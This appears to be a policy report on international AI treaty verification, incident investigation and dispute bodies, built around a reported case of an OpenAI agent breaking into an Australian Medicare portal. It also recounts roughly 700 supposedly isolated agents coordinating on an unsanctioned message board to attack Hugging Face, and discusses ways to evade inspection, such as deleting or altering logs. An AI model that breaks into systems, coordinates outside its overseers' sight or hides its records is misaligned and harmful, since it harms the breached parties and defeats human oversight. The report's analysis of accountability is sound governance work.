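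The draft's own premise also counts against the veto. No government would sign such an agreement unless it believed that a secret project anywhere could lead to human extinction. A government that believed this should care more about inspecting its rival than about keeping inspectors out of its own sites. It might still hope to inspect its rival while keeping the right to refuse inspections itself, but its rival would want the same, and states normally use treaties to give up such advantages together. The veto is easier to defend in a milder agreement, where the stakes would not justify opening a military data centre.

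### Whether AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

Sceptics argue that an AI inspectorate could not verify compliance as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal its containers and detect traces of it long after it has been removed. A chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or recommending films, and an operator can stop a run and delete its records before inspectors arrive. States can also spread training across many small sites, and they can copy a finished model's weights, which they cannot do with plutonium.

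The computing needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the most a person could keep without declaring them, could train it in about a week.

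Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, meters built into chips to count their operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Meanwhile, advanced chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make the chips harder to track.

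That concentration is the main reason to think AI might be easier to inspect in some respects. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A verifier could watch a few factories and follow the chips from there. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power. Ansari adds that hardware checks do not have to be tamper-proof. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves signs, because a state that cheats then risks being caught.

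This reply works better for training than for inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on whether anyone was training a new one. By November 2026, Burnham was warning that AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves without human control. If models can do AI research, inspectors would also have to know what the running models were working on, which is harder to check and would expose more of their users' secrets.

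Because AI training is coming to need less computing power, the draft also bans research that would make it much more efficient. Counting chips can't verify this ban, so verification would rely on interviews, auditors placed in high-risk organizations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills, and they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They admit that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

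## Proposed bodies to investigate and settle AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or nearly does. Dealing with one involves reporting it, finding out what happened, and deciding who pays. Proposals for international bodies often treat these as a single job, although they depend on different people. Reporting depends on the company's willingness to admit a problem, investigation depends on whoever holds the company's records, and payment depends on someone with authority over the company or its government.

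### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the previous event |
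|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 9 |

A rule requiring OpenAI to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have cut about 26 of these 92 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, when neither the company nor the Australian agency had noticed anything. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

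Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach while attending the United Nations General Assembly and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, investigated. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

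In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties.

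| Route | Who could start it | Whose agreement it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the company | The Australian government | Nobody's | Apology and task force |
| Criminal case | Australian police and prosecutors | Nobody's | No charges |
| New law | The Australian parliament | Nobody's | A bill planned for 2027 |
| Speech at the United Nations | Any member state | Nobody's | Albanese spoke in September |
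| International Court of Justice | Australia, against the United States | The United States | No case |
| Arbitration or inquiry in The Hague | Australia, with OpenAI or the United States | Both sides | No case |

Australia pursued or considered the routes it could take alone. There is no sign that it tried the other two, and it had little reason to. OpenAI admitted the breach and offered evidence, so the facts were no more in dispute than after the crash of Cosmos 954. Albanese called the direct effects minor. Accusing the United States would also have strained relations with Australia's main ally over something the US government had apparently not done.

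### Who would have heard sooner

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria. If regulators in Australia and California both used it, they could more easily tell when two incidents had the same cause. But the framework does not oblige companies to report incidents.

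Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, deal with the next step, which is deciding whether a reported incident deserves attention from other countries. An assessor works through eight criteria and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues did not test the Medicare breach, but the likely answers for it are these:

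| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, apply? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable |
| 4. Pattern | Do other recent incidents share the cause? | Probably, given Hugging Face |
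| 5. Harm | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | No |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Probably not |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that affects others? | Yes |

If an AI agent breaking into a government server counts as a loss of control, the third criterion requires escalation however much harm it causes. If it doesn't, the eighth criterion leads to an alert. The closest case in the paper's tests, misalignment by an autonomous agent, ended as an alert.

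Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five resulted in escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign and a wave of deepfake images of people who had not consented. Two resulted in alerts. Three were discarded: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a military use of AI to choose targets, and a failure to pass on a credible warning.

Since the designers tested their own rules on cases they had chosen, the results show where the rules are hard to apply but not how often they would fail. The deepfake result also required some judgement. The case passed the severity test once the assessors counted the images together, but Gomez and colleagues report that it did not reach the required level in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions.

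Their more useful finding is that a trigger can only work if somebody has the data and has agreed what counts as an incident. In the Medicare case, no trigger could have worked before August. After that, OpenAI had the data but mostly lacked a legal reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, usually require harm to have occurred. SB 53 sets thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The Medicare breach would have fallen far short of those thresholds. One SB 53 trigger requires no harm, but it covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

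Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Under a threshold of 50 injuries, sixty incidents with one injury each would not count. EU rules for banks, by contrast, already require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause. Some harms appear as a rate across many users rather than as separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally. An investigator or a tribunal needs a particular event, so a statistical office is better suited to this kind of harm.

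France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November 2026. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Call promises alerts between governments and companies. Signatories commit to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems, and "recognize the value" of timely reports on serious cyber and AI control incidents. They promise less about a new body, saying only that they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

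The Paris Call sets no deadline for companies to send an alert and no penalty for those that don't. The French group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The list of signatories has changed since the launch. Anadolu Ajansı (2026), in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, reported six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. Both lists include OpenAI, but neither includes Australia, the United States or China.

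If the Paris Call had existed in August, OpenAI would have had a public promise to keep and perhaps a person to contact. That might have shortened the 29 days it spent preparing its account. An agreed contact point would probably have saved most of the nine days Australian officials took to pass the message upwards.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

Most international courts and commissions hear claims between states. To use one, Australia would have had to blame the United States for what a private company's software did.

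The usual test comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Nicaraguan contras but was not responsible for their breaches of the laws of war. In the case of the Australian medical spending lookup, nobody has suggested that the American government directed an agent to do it.

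A second argument is that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another country. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that it must have known about. The argument fails against the United States for the June breach, since OpenAI itself did not know about it. It would be stronger for a later breach. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". A government that does nothing after several disclosures will find it harder to plead ignorance, though lawyers would still disagree about how much supervision it owed.

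States can also agree to settle a claim without first deciding whether a government controlled the company that caused the harm. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. Canada agreed in 1935 to answer for the damage before an arbitration tribunal, although nobody had shown that it controlled the company. The tribunal awarded the United States 78,000 dollars in 1938, on top of 350,000 dollars that Canada had already agreed to pay, and in 1941 it set limits on the smelter's emissions. The case is the best precedent for an interstate panel on AI incidents, but it depended on Canada's consent.

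The Space Liability Convention avoids this problem by making launching states liable for private satellites too. No treaty does this for AI agents, and under such a treaty the United States would have to accept the largest share of the risk, since so many developers are American. Governments can also license space launches one by one because each needs a rocket and a launch site. That would be harder with AI agents, since a company can start thousands of them in an afternoon.

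A panel that heard claims directly against companies would not have to attribute a company's conduct to a state. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's office already handles cases between governments and companies, so OpenAI and Australia could have gone there. But a company has to agree, either in advance or after the incident, and OpenAI had no reason to agree once it had apologised and escaped prosecution.

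### Who holds the records

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had server records, but they could not show why the agent behaved as it did, what instructions it had, or how many similar attempts had failed. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of evaluation and training runs, which only OpenAI could have done. The Australian reviewers accepted this when they wrote that developers have the "greatest visibility" of their models' behaviour.

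Any investigator therefore needs either the company's cooperation or a court order. An international panel normally cannot compel a private company, but national courts can. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state needed nobody's consent to file. An American judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents, make its engineers testify and enforce a judgment against the company's bank accounts.

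Australia has weaker versions of the same tools. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how the country's criminal and privacy laws may apply to a breach by an AI agent. Australian police can also ask American authorities for electronic evidence, because both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. That route is slow, but American authorities can compel OpenAI to hand over evidence, which a new international panel could not do unless its member states passed laws to back it up.

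Outside evaluators are faster than either. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August, within weeks. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This was a better account of the facts than most interstate inquiries have produced, and no government had to accuse anyone first. But an evaluator has no legal right to records, so a company can refuse it or limit what it sees. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

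Aviation investigations combine national powers with foreign participation. Gomez and colleagues mention the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which require states to investigate near misses as well as accidents, without assigning blame. Under those rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built may send representatives. On that model, Australia would have run the Medicare inquiry, American officials would have taken part, and OpenAI would have supplied the records through them. The arrangement needs a treaty duty to cooperate but no standing panel, so it would not create a new body that could go unused.

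The no-blame rule is a reason to have separate bodies take reports, investigate incidents and award damages. If one body did all three, companies would consult their lawyers before telling it anything. Engineers also speak more freely when their answers cannot be used to convict them. One of the Australian recommendations is that the government explore legal protections for companies that report incidents. Another is that it consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct, which could discourage reporting. A government can have both if it limits how prosecutors may use reports and punishes failing to report more heavily than the incident itself.

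### Who pays

Compensation is the least developed of the three jobs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines compensation for other cross-border harms, including vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. The approaches that might carry over to AI are strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault; a common fund for paying claims; and "channelling", which puts all the liability for an accident on one party. In nuclear law that party is the plant's operator, and its government may cover costs above the operator's insurance limit.

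Channelling, in which a treaty names the liable company in advance, would help most where several companies share responsibility. Tran's example is a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is the obvious defendant, but it may have little money, and whether the American company is also liable remains unsettled. If a treaty named the local firm, victims might be left with a defendant unable to pay. Naming the American company would make it pay for harm from products it never saw and might discourage it from releasing open models.

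Tran sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly somebody must respond. Private insurance works best for simple risks with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. The Medicare breach was of this kind, although the loss was nearly zero. Insurers need government backing to cover large nuclear accidents. A sudden and complicated crisis, such as an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure, would require governments to act together within hours, and a tribunal could help only afterwards.

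Governments have reason to hesitate over a common fund. Taxpayers can reasonably cover the rare injuries vaccines cause because vaccines protect everybody, but Tran asks whether taxpayers should do the same for a commercial technology. A levy on developers would remove that objection, but the countries where they are based would have to collect it, and Tran expects competition between governments over AI to make binding rules difficult.

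Tran deliberately proposes no institution. Nor do the OECD's framework, the criteria of Gomez and colleagues or the Paris Call provide for an arbitration body for AI incidents:

| Proposal | Reporting | Finding out what happened | Deciding who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | A common form with 29 criteria | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gomez and colleagues | Criteria for telling other countries | Nothing | Nothing |
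| Paris Call | Voluntary alerts | Independent evaluation of models, where appropriate | A call for clearer national laws |
| Tran | Nothing | Nothing | Principles, but no institution |

### What an international panel could add

National courts, regulators and evaluators have handled or are still handling the Medicare and Hugging Face cases without an international body. Both cases were easy in that the developer had admitted what happened and the injured party was either an American company or a wealthy ally of the United States.

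Many countries lack what Australia had: an intelligence agency able to investigate, a prime minister whose complaint Altman would hear, and a market large enough for a threat of regulation to matter. Even with these advantages, the Australian reviewers recommended encouraging AI companies to do research and training in the country "to maximise leverage" over them. A government with no prospect of attracting a laboratory would have to rely on the companies' goodwill.

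Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign company's AI agent does 400,000 dollars of damage to a hospital in a small country. A lawsuit in the company's home courts would cost 300,000 dollars and have a 60 percent chance of success. The hospital would expect to lose 60,000 dollars by suing (0.6 × 400,000 − 300,000), so it doesn't sue. If an arbitration panel could hear the same claim for 50,000 dollars, with the same chance of success, the hospital could expect to gain 190,000 dollars. The company would know this and would probably offer to settle. The hospital's alternative, A in the inequality, is close to zero, as it was for investors when they began to use ICSID.

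ICSID is also a model for getting the company's consent. Developers could make standing offers to arbitrate with foreign victims, as states did with investors, and states could require this of any company that wanted to sell AI services to them. A small country could not insist on this alone, but a group like the signatories of the Paris Call, which include Sierra Leone, France, Japan and Britain, could. Victims would have a way to enforce their awards, because more than 170 countries have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards in their courts, with limited exceptions.

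Developers might accept such a scheme to avoid defending themselves in dozens of countries, and the Paris Call already links clearer responsibility to "legal certainty" for them. The scheme would not cover a criminal who downloads and modifies an open model, or a company whose government protects it. A victim would also still have to show which company's agent caused the damage, and that company would hold the evidence. To address this, a panel could presume against a company that withheld its logs.

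A panel could also be useful after an incident between rival powers. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company shuts down an American port. The Chinese government says it was a training accident, and the American government suspects an attack. American courts could hear a claim, but they could not make the company hand over its logs in China, and neither government would believe an investigation by the other. A finding from experts whom both had accepted might let them de-escalate, as the admirals' report on the Dogger Bank did for Britain and Russia. Both governments would have to consent, but they might do so quickly if they feared a war.

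The incidents most likely to cause a crisis would be the hardest to investigate, since a full set of logs would reveal how the model works and perhaps what a military customer uses it for. They might also never reach an international assessor. In the tests by Gomez and colleagues, a military incident failed the second criterion because existing laws exempt military systems.

Governments could also alter the logs. As a partial remedy, developers could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral office. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the logs that reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anybody changes them. After an incident, experts could check the logs they received against the fingerprint. This would not catch a developer that kept false records from the start. The deposits would be routine and require no accusation, but they would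 have to begin before the incident. A panel that two governments set up in the middle of a crisis could not recover records that a company had already deleted.

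## Proposed courts and councils for disputes about AI rules

Governments may agree on what an AI company did but disagree about whether a rule forbade it. Suppose a treaty caps the retraining of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, and a company retrains one twice, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP each time. One government counts two lawful runs, and another counts a single unlawful run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could not settle this disagreement even if they accounted for every chip, because it is about what the treaty means.

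Proposals for deciding disputes about AI rules range from a council of two governments to arbitration that the public could use. Several existing courts could also hear some of these disputes.

### A council of two

The MIRI draft treaty, whose Article X covers challenge inspections, leaves disputes to its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Under Article XI, Scher and colleagues propose these steps:

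1. A member that doubts another's compliance notifies that state, the Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the Council to rule or request a challenge inspection.
4. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
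5. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes.

Scher and colleagues would give an accused state five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state, not to the Council, which can find a violation only by consensus. If the United States accused China, China could explain itself on the fifth day and then block a finding indefinitely by withholding its vote.

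The Council would work better for disputes in which Washington and Beijing had no stake, which might include one between Brazil and India. But states without a seat have little say in the rules. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, without a vote of the other members, so a government could be judged under a rule it had opposed. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions.

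Scher and colleagues took parts of their Article XI from Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also starts with negotiation and lets states turn to the treaty's own bodies. The Convention allows two states to refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree, but Article XI names no outside court.

The Convention also keeps both the accuser and the accused out of the decision on a challenge inspection. That rule would not work in a Council of two, because nobody would be left to decide. The space claims commission's mix of one member from each side and a neutral chairman would suit the two powers better.

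The two powers' trade deal suggests they would resist a neutral chairman. Under the "Phase One" agreement of January 2020, complaints went up through officials to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. If those two disagreed, the complaining state could retaliate. The other state could leave the agreement if it thought the retaliation was in bad faith, but it could not appeal to anyone. China bought less than 60 percent of the American goods and services it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021. Washington announced no penalty under the agreement, and in October 2025 it opened an investigation under its own Section 301 instead. Article XI resembles this arrangement, but the retaliation it allows could include military strikes.

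### Arbitration for governments, companies and the public

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes the widest access to dispute settlement. It recommends mediation and binding arbitration for disputes among governments, companies, research institutions and the public, as part of a wider system centred on the United Nations. The conference is an organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project.

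Their main model is the World Trade Organization, which they praise for binding arbitration and for balancing its members' interests. They do not discuss its Appellate Body, which had stopped working almost six years earlier. They also don't say who would appoint the arbitrators, though the Appellate Body failed over appointments. A mandate from the UN General Assembly, which they suggest for a related coordinating platform, could help with appointments, because the Assembly can elect people by vote and no state has a veto. But states and companies would still have to consent to arbitration, because the Assembly cannot oblige them to take part.

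The World Internet Conference also lists the York–Antwerp Rules, which offer a more promising way to get consent. If a ship's crew throws some of the cargo overboard to save the vessel, these rules divide the loss among the owners of the ship and of all the cargo. Companies write the rules into shipping contracts, and whichever court or arbitrator hears a dispute applies them. The shipping industry has used them since the nineteenth century without a special court that a government could disable.

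Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would also rely on contracts. Bayer, a communications scholar in Budapest, wants the European Union to start an organization of states, companies, researchers and civil society groups that deals only with catastrophic risks. It would license the interfaces (APIs) that connect customers' software to powerful models. An operator or customer that broke the organization's principles could lose its licence or access keys, or appear on a public list of offenders. States could veto the founding standards but not their enforcement, so no government could disable enforcement to protect its own companies, the way the United States disabled the Appellate Body.

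Bayer provides rights of appeal but does not specify who would hear the appeals. Bayer already borrows from ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, and ICANN's process for trademark disputes offers one model. Since 1999, anyone who registers a name ending in .com has agreed by contract that a trademark owner may challenge it before an independent panel. The panel can only cancel or transfer the name, and the company through which it was registered carries out the decision unless the loser goes to court within ten days. The process does not require a government to make an accusation or the loser to cooperate with the penalty. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, received more than 6,000 of these complaints a year in 2023 and 2024.

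AI licences could work in a similar way, but only for models that customers reach through an interface, because anyone can download an open model and run it privately. Bayer acknowledges gaps of this kind, including unregistered and private systems. A bigger difficulty is that the leading companies Bayer names (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) are American, and the United States could forbid them to cut off a customer it wanted to protect. The EU could make a licence a condition of selling in Europe, but the scheme would then depend on European law for enforcement, and European courts would probably hear the disputes.

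### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Only one of the proposed organizations is close to existing. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brazil, Cuba and Serbia are also founders (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam sent representatives to sign on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

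China's legislature ratified the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that on 9 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members. The United States is not one of them. The organization is still being set up, and Guo said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

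Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers the organization's status and aims but mentions no procedure for disputes. If the agreement has one, it may well be limited to talks between members, as it is under the 2002 charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that China helped to found.

Members who wanted a mediator could use the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in 2025. Under its founding convention, *关于建立国际调解院的公约*, a mediator cannot impose a solution, and joining does not commit a state to mediate any particular dispute. This procedure is weaker than conciliation at the OSCE Court, which a member can at least start without the other state's consent.

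Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) for a new organization that could set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and resolve disputes. It would cover only civilian AI. States would begin with a general convention and add specific obligations later, as they became willing. Huang does not design the dispute procedure.

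If an AI organization founded and hosted by China set up a tribunal, most complaints about unsafe models would be against Chinese companies, because China probably does far more AI development than all the other members combined. The host government would therefore be the accused in most of these cases. Even if the judges were fair, a small member that depends on Chinese technology would hesitate to file a complaint.

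Huang's most practical suggestion comes from aviation. A country that departs from an International Civil Aviation Organization standard must notify the organization of the difference, and Huang credits this duty with building a habit of compliance. A similar duty for AI would reveal disagreements about the rules without one country having to accuse another.

### The Council of Europe's convention

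The only binding international treaty devoted to AI in general is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries that runs the European Court of Human Rights.

Under Article 29, states that disagree about the convention's meaning or application must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", including through the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one. There is no court or arbitration panel, and the accused state can refuse any method of settlement. The convention also excludes national security activities, so many of the most serious disputes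 would fall outside it.

Environmental treaties often go a little further. *Article 11* of UNEP's 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer lets a state declare in writing that it accepts arbitration, the International Court of Justice or both as compulsory. Only a few of the 198 members have done so. If the two sides in a dispute have not accepted the same procedure, either can demand conciliation. No state is known to have used any of these procedures under the convention.

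States have often used a different procedure under the same ozone regime. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement under the ozone convention, has an Implementation Committee of ten governments that the other members elect. The committee reviews the figures that states report each year. Almost all its cases have come from the treaty's secretariat, after it noticed a discrepancy, or from states that admitted a problem. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not phase out the banned chemicals on time, and it later got international funding to close the factories that made them. The committee is a political body that judges its own members, but states use it because it mostly offers help and no state has to accuse another.

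AI rules could use this approach for breaches that a government would like to fix, such as a regulator too short of staff to test models. It would work less well on a government that was hiding something, whereas Russia had reason to admit its failure because it wanted the money.

### Courts and panels that could hear AI disputes now

The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled on a case involving facial recognition. In 2019 the Moscow police arrested a man who had ridden the metro with a cardboard figure of a political protester, apparently after finding him with the help of facial recognition cameras. He complained to the Court himself, without needing a government to file for him, and in 2023 it held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. AI developers can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to review fines that the European Commission imposes on them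 under the AI Act.

Trade panels can hear disputes about AI products and chips. In December 2022, China complained at the World Trade Organization about American limits on exports of advanced chips used to train AI. The United States answered that the WTO could not judge a matter of national security, and China does not seem to have asked for a panel since. Even if a panel had ruled for China, the United States could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear cases. It did this over its steel and aluminium tariffs after panels rejected the same defence.

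Some trade agreements let states settle disputes outside the WTO. China and Serbia, both founders of the new AI organization, have such an agreement. Its dispute chapter, *第九章 争端解决*, published by China's Ministry of Commerce, lets the complaining state choose between the WTO and a tribunal set up under the agreement if the dispute falls under both WTO rules and the agreement. The accused state must reply to a request for talks within 10 days. If it does not, or if talks do not begin within 30 days, the complainant can ask for a tribunal. If Serbia restricted a Chinese AI service in a way that broke the agreement, China could therefore start a case without Serbia's consent.

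The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bans members from demanding a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling software, with an exception for specific investigations. If Canada required every foreign AI developer to hand over its code before launch, the United States could challenge the requirement before a dispute panel.

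The history of these panels also shows how much appointments matter. Under NAFTA, the previous agreement, a government could stall a case by refusing to help choose the panel, as the United States did in a dispute over Mexican sugar. NAFTA's general panels for disputes between governments issued three rulings in 26 years. The 2020 agreement closed most of the loopholes that allowed such stalling, and its panels issued five rulings by the end of 2024. Other causes, such as the WTO's loss of its Appellate Body, may have contributed to the increase, but the governments and the kinds of trade dispute were largely the same.

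### How the designs compare

The questions from the comparison of used and unused bodies give these answers:

| Design | Who can file | Can the accused block it? | Can companies file? | Appointments under pressure | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Any member | Yes, if it is the United States or China | No | Either power can block the technical body's head | Sanctions, cyberattacks or strikes |
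| Arbitration, World Internet Conference | Governments, companies, researchers, the public | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | National courts |
| Licensing body, Bayer | Not specified, but those affected can appeal | No state veto over enforcement | Yes, by appeal | Rotating seats and open nominations | Companies' own terms, European law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No procedure announced | Not known | Not known | Not known | Direct talks |
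| Council of Europe convention | Any member | Yes | No | No judges to appoint | Direct talks, human rights court |
| WTO | Any member | By appealing into the void, unless both sides joined the interim arrangement | No | Panels have a fallback, but one state can block the Appellate Body | Talks or tariffs |
| US–Mexico–Canada panels | Any of the three states | Not easily | No | The other side can go ahead | Tariffs |

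The new proposals are weakest on appointments, although negotiators could copy the fallback rules in the ICSID Convention and many other agreements.

### A council or a court

Supporters of a political council usually argue that it is fast and that powerful states will accept it. Its members can trade concessions, keep secrets and order technical measures, whereas judges mostly decide who was right. A council can also respond to a danger even when no one has broken an existing rule.

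A council acts quickly only when its members agree, and a court can sometimes act faster. In February 2022 Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice to order Russia to stop its invasion, and the Court did so 18 days later. In 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took 39 days to order Russia to release the Ukrainian sailors it had seized near the Kerch Strait. The OPCW's Executive Council took three months in 2020 to respond to its investigators' finding that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, and it had to decide by a vote because its members could not reach consensus. However, neither court order brought quick compliance. Russia ignored the first and released the sailors months after the second, in a prisoner exchange.

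An independent court appeals to smaller states, which can hope to win there against larger ones, but its independence makes powerful states wary. Powerful states can decline to join, as the United States and China probably would with a compulsory AI court, or pressure the judges from outside. In 2025 the United States, which does not belong to the International Criminal Court, sanctioned several of the court's judges over cases involving American troops and Israel. Judges who ruled against a large AI company might also face sanctions.

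The choice between a two-power council and a compulsory court depends partly on what else a state gives up by staying out of the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten disputes arise under an AI agreement in its first decade, six accusing the United States or China and four accusing other members. Each ruling is worth 1, and having both powers under the agreement's routine checks is worth 5. With a two-power council, both powers join, and the agreement settles only the four disputes against other members, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. With a compulsory court, there is a 20 percent chance that both powers join, for a total of 6 + 4 + 5 = 15. Otherwise both stay out, and the court settles only the four. The expected total is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2.

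On these numbers, the court is the better choice only if the routine checks are worth less than 1.5. If the court were optional, a power could refuse it and still join the agreement, and the expected total would be 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.2. But states can indefinitely decline to accept the court or let their acceptance lapse, as the OSCE Court's members did with their arbitration declarations.

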